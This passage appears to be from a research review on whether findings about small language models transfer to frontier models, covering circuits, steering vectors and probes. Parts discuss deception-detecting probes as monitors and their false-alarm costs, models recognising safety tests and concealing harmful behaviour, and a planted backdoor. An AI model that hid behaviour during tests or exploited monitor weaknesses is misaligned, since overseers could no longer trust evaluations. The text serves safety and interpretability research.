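To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare models before and after post-training, varying the pretraining and post-training data independently:

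| Pair of models | Expected similarity if pretraining is responsible | Expected similarity if shared post-training is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Separately pretrained, no post-training | High | Low |
| Separately pretrained, same post-training data | High | High |
| Separately pretrained, independently made post-training data | High | Low |

Existing chat models mostly resemble the second row, where both explanations predict the same result, so only the first and third rows can distinguish between them. The maps should come from neutral text, and the pretraining text should contain few chatbot transcripts, because these could teach a base model the assistant persona. Base models have not learned to refuse consistently, so the comparison for refusal would have to use the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, which may not be the one that later controls refusal.

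## Studying frontier models through smaller ones

Most research on the internals of language models uses models much smaller than the ones people use every day. Outside researchers seldom have a choice, because developers usually keep the weights of their most capable models private. Even when the weights are public, large models can take too much compute to study. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters but left out the two largest because the search required too much compute. Developers also use small models to develop tools for larger ones. *Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models* describes tools that Anthropic built on an 18-layer language model before applying them to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

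Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Martian, propose in *Position* that the law require any laboratory releasing a frontier model to publish a small proxy model, or "analog", within three months. The laboratory would distil the frontier model into the analog, which would have 0.5–5% as many parameters and the same training data. The researchers estimate that an analog with eight billion parameters would cost about $93,000. Their case depends on the claim that safety and interpretability interventions "reliably transfer" from small models to much larger ones. Whether this is true depends on what researchers want to transfer.

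### Four inferences and what they require

| Inference about the larger model | What the two models must share | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same method will work | Enough structure for the method to find | Successful use on several sizes, ideally including one close to the target |
| The same feature will exist | A represented property | The same finding in several sizes and families, or a search of the target |
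| A given direction or circuit can be reused | Geometry or algorithm | Tests on the target, compared with random controls and the target's own direction or circuit |
| A safety property will hold | Behaviour on inputs that nobody has tested | Tests of the target itself, including conditions under which the property might fail |

A method can work on a model that lacks a particular feature, and two models can represent the same feature in different directions. A method's success on both a small model and a frontier model is therefore weak evidence that they share a particular feature, and a shared feature is weak evidence that they represent it in the same direction.

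Some parts of a finding about a circuit may also carry over when others do not. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes a component's function, position, timing of development in training, interactions with other components, and geometry. Trott examined attention to the preceding token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. Heads that specialise in this emerged after roughly two billion tokens of training, somewhat earlier and more strongly in larger models. The layers in which they appeared varied much more, so one could predict when such a head will appear in another Pythia model more confidently than where. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the output.

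### Methods and features

Methods developed on small models have transferred fairly well to larger ones. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) applied techniques from small models to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla to study how it answers multiple-choice questions. One technique was to replace a component's activations with those from a prompt that had a different correct answer. Of about 5,200 attention heads and other components, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the correct letter.

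The researchers had less success explaining what these components represent. Some heads seemed to use a feature for "nth item in a list", but this only partly explained their behaviour when the answer labels were random letters instead of A, B, C and D. So a method that scales well for locating a computation can still leave much of it unexplained.

Methods that work on large models can also fail on small ones, so researchers who test methods only on small models may discard useful ones. Anthropic's Jacobian lens is meant to improve on the older logit lens, which applies a model's output layer directly to earlier activations. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* describes an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce this improvement on a model much smaller than Claude. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page offers lenses for 36 open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and notes that interventions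 on smaller models easily overshoot. Neuronpedia also describes a tool that puts activations into words. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the tool worked for simple concepts but did not reproduce complex findings such as planning in poetry.

Anthropic's reports provide some evidence that features recur across model sizes. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found a latent for eyes that activated on descriptions in several languages, on faces made of keyboard characters and on code for drawing a face. An "@" activated it only after earlier lines had made clear that the characters formed a picture. They found latents of this kind in models from Haiku 3.5 to the more advanced Sonnet 4.5. The researchers call the work preliminary. They looked for particular concepts instead of matching whole dictionaries, so their results don't show what proportion of features recur.

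Broader patterns can also recur across models of different sizes. In the 1B, 12B and 27B Gemma 3 models, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that the overlap in active latents between sentences depended more on a shared script than on a shared language. Llama 3.1 8B had lower overlaps but the same ordering.

A latent in a larger model may have a different role from a similar-looking latent in a smaller one. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two latents in one model that both activate on the word "green". When they asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent affected numerical colour codes. If latents with similar activations can have such different effects within one model, researchers need to test a latent's effects again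 in each new model.

### Circuits across Pythia sizes

Tigges and colleagues tested whether circuits stay the same as models grow. They used four simple tasks, including the indirect-object task, in which a model must name the person who receives a drink. At many points over 300 billion tokens of training, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of a model's performance. To test each set, they replaced the activations on all other connections with those from a misleading prompt.

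Models of different sizes used the same types of component and the same main steps. Induction heads emerged in most models soon after two billion training tokens, and heads that copy the correct name emerged after two to eight billion. The individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after about four billion tokens and stopped after about 30 billion, but other heads took over, so the model could still do the task. Larger models generally had larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and the number of components. They also used a type of head for detecting repeated names that was missing from Pythia-160M's circuit.

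A small Pythia model is therefore a good guide to the general steps in a larger one, but not to which heads carry them out. This may not hold for other model families, since all Pythia models have similar designs and the same training data. Xu found that different kinds of head contributed most to the indirect-object task in three models of about the same size. Tigges and colleagues also expect that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may give different results.

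### Directions and the cost of a small loss

Upadhyay and colleagues rely heavily on other groups' experiments with steering vectors. Oozeer and colleagues used a vector from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to suppress a planted backdoor in models with 1.5 billion and three billion. Lee and colleagues transferred vectors from Llama models with one billion or three billion parameters to one with eight billion. The target models in these experiments were at most eight times as large as the source models, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times as large as its smaller analog. Some vectors have failed to transfer between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which are much closer in size than that.

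Distilling the analog from the frontier model might not solve this problem, because Nielsen and colleagues found that student models can lose concepts that their teachers represent.

Probes tend to transfer better than steering vectors, but a modest loss can matter a great deal if the probe is a monitor for rare behaviour. AUROC is the usual name for the ranking probability that Sadeghi and Becker used, where 0.5 is chance. Suppose a probe for deception has an AUROC of 0.95 and keeps 85% of its above-chance performance when researchers transfer it to a larger model. Its new AUROC is

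0.5 + 0.85 × (0.95 − 0.5) ≈ 0.88.

Now suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves deception, so a million conversations include 100 cases. If the probe's scores for honest and deceptive conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half the cases has these results:

| | AUROC 0.95 | AUROC 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive conversations caught | 50 | 50 |
| Honest conversations flagged | 10,000 (1.0%) | 47,000 (4.7%) |
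| False alarms per case caught | 200 | about 930 |

The transferred probe raises nearly five times as many false alarms. If reviewers could handle only 10,000, it would catch 26 cases instead of 50.

A developer can measure the probe's false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations with the larger model. But the developer needs examples of that model being deceptive to measure how many cases the probe misses, and such examples may be hard to find if the behaviour is rare.

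### Abilities and behaviours missing from the proxy

Some abilities and behaviours may appear only in large models, which would make them impossible to study in small ones. Google DeepMind (2025) gave this as a reason for extending Gemma Scope, its public set of interpretability tools, to the whole Gemma 3 family, including the 27-billion-parameter model.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the correct letter on 68% of multiple-choice questions, while the seven-billion version did so on 26%, about the rate expected from guessing. The smaller model reached 32% when Lieberum and colleagues scored the text of the answers instead of the letters. It had some of the knowledge but could not connect it to a label, so researchers could not have found the circuit for choosing letters by studying that model. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the ability appears only in the larger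 model because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard. If so, a small model trained on more of these questions might be a suitable proxy for the large one.

A test can also make a model seem to lack an ability it has. GPT-2 small ranked the correct name first in only 13% of Xu's indirect-object prompts, although researchers had already worked out the circuit for this task in the same model.

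Awareness of being tested is a more serious safety concern, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobian lens sometimes detected concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" in Claude models during safety tests. Removing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the models had otherwise concealed. Researchers would miss this problem if they studied a proxy that did not recognise the tests.

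Researchers disagree about whether small models can be used to predict test awareness in larger ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) bases its claim on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but excludes Qwen models because of anomalies that its researchers attributed partly to contaminated benchmarks. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. Manek fitted probes to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts, and also asked the models directly which kind each prompt was. These are some of the results:

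| Model | Best probe's AUROC | Depth of best layer | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.79 | 97% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.69 | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.73 | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 89% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 | 98% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 30% | 51% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the last column. Neither family improved steadily with size, and Gemma got worse. The best layer also changed with size, so a researcher who monitored the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at the depth that worked best in the 3-billion-parameter model would miss the strongest signal.

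Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction between tests and deployment more abstractly and make it available in earlier layers. But a probe in the first few layers could also be picking up differences in vocabulary. The scores are probably somewhat inflated too, because Manek selected the best layer using the test prompts. More importantly, a model that can tell tests from deployment does not necessarily behave differently in the two. The results are a good reason not to extrapolate findings about test awareness from small models to frontier ones, but they do not show that small models lack it.

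Differences in post-training can matter regardless of model size. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared a base model with its post-trained version and found that post-training gave the model's internal representations the assistant's point of view. Reactions such as concern about safety appeared while the model was still processing the user's message. An open model with different post-training may not have the same reactions. A distilled analog should be a better proxy here than an unrelated open model, which is an advantage of Upadhyay and colleagues' proposal.

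Finding nothing dangerous in a proxy is especially weak evidence that the model it stands in for is safe. Barez and colleagues raise this problem for SAEs and similar tools, which only approximate a model's activations. If the approximation contains no deception circuit, the model itself may still have one, because the approximation might reproduce its behaviour by other means. Studying a smaller language model adds a second problem, since the larger one may have mechanisms that the smaller one never learned. Chang and colleagues found that even pretraining runs of the same size can differ in safety.

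### Ranking hypotheses for the larger model

Defenders of proxies can accept these objections and make the more modest claim that small models help researchers decide what to test first on a large one. Bello and colleagues describe small models as a "sandbox" for studying phenomena that extend to larger models.

The best evidence on using small models to study large ones comes from research on training. Developers often train small models on several datasets, then train the large model on the dataset that worked best. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses "decision accuracy" to mean how often small and large models agree on which of two datasets is better. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) drew on more than 20,000 training runs. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 with standard learning rates but above 0.92 when the small models used much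 lower ones. Small models can therefore rank datasets well, but only if researchers train them appropriately.

Predicting the size of an effect is harder than ranking. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of one with 268 million. They got an accurate trend only after trying 256 combinations of training settings at each size, and with 16 the results were too noisy to use. They warn that extrapolation compounds small errors, and recommend using small models mainly to understand qualitatively how a design behaves as the model grows. They used this approach to correctly identify where to place the normalisation layers in larger transformers, a question that took researchers years to settle.

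These studies ranked datasets and designs, so they do not show that small models can also rank features or circuits by importance. Suppose researchers have 1,000 hypotheses about what drives a behaviour in a large model, ten of which are true, and they use a small model to rank them. If seven of the ten appear in the top 100, testing only those 100 on the large model would find seven causes with a tenth of the work. It would miss the other three, so the researchers still could not conclude that they had found every cause.

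Running those tests also requires access to the large model. Its developer has that access, but the outside researchers who most need a proxy do not.
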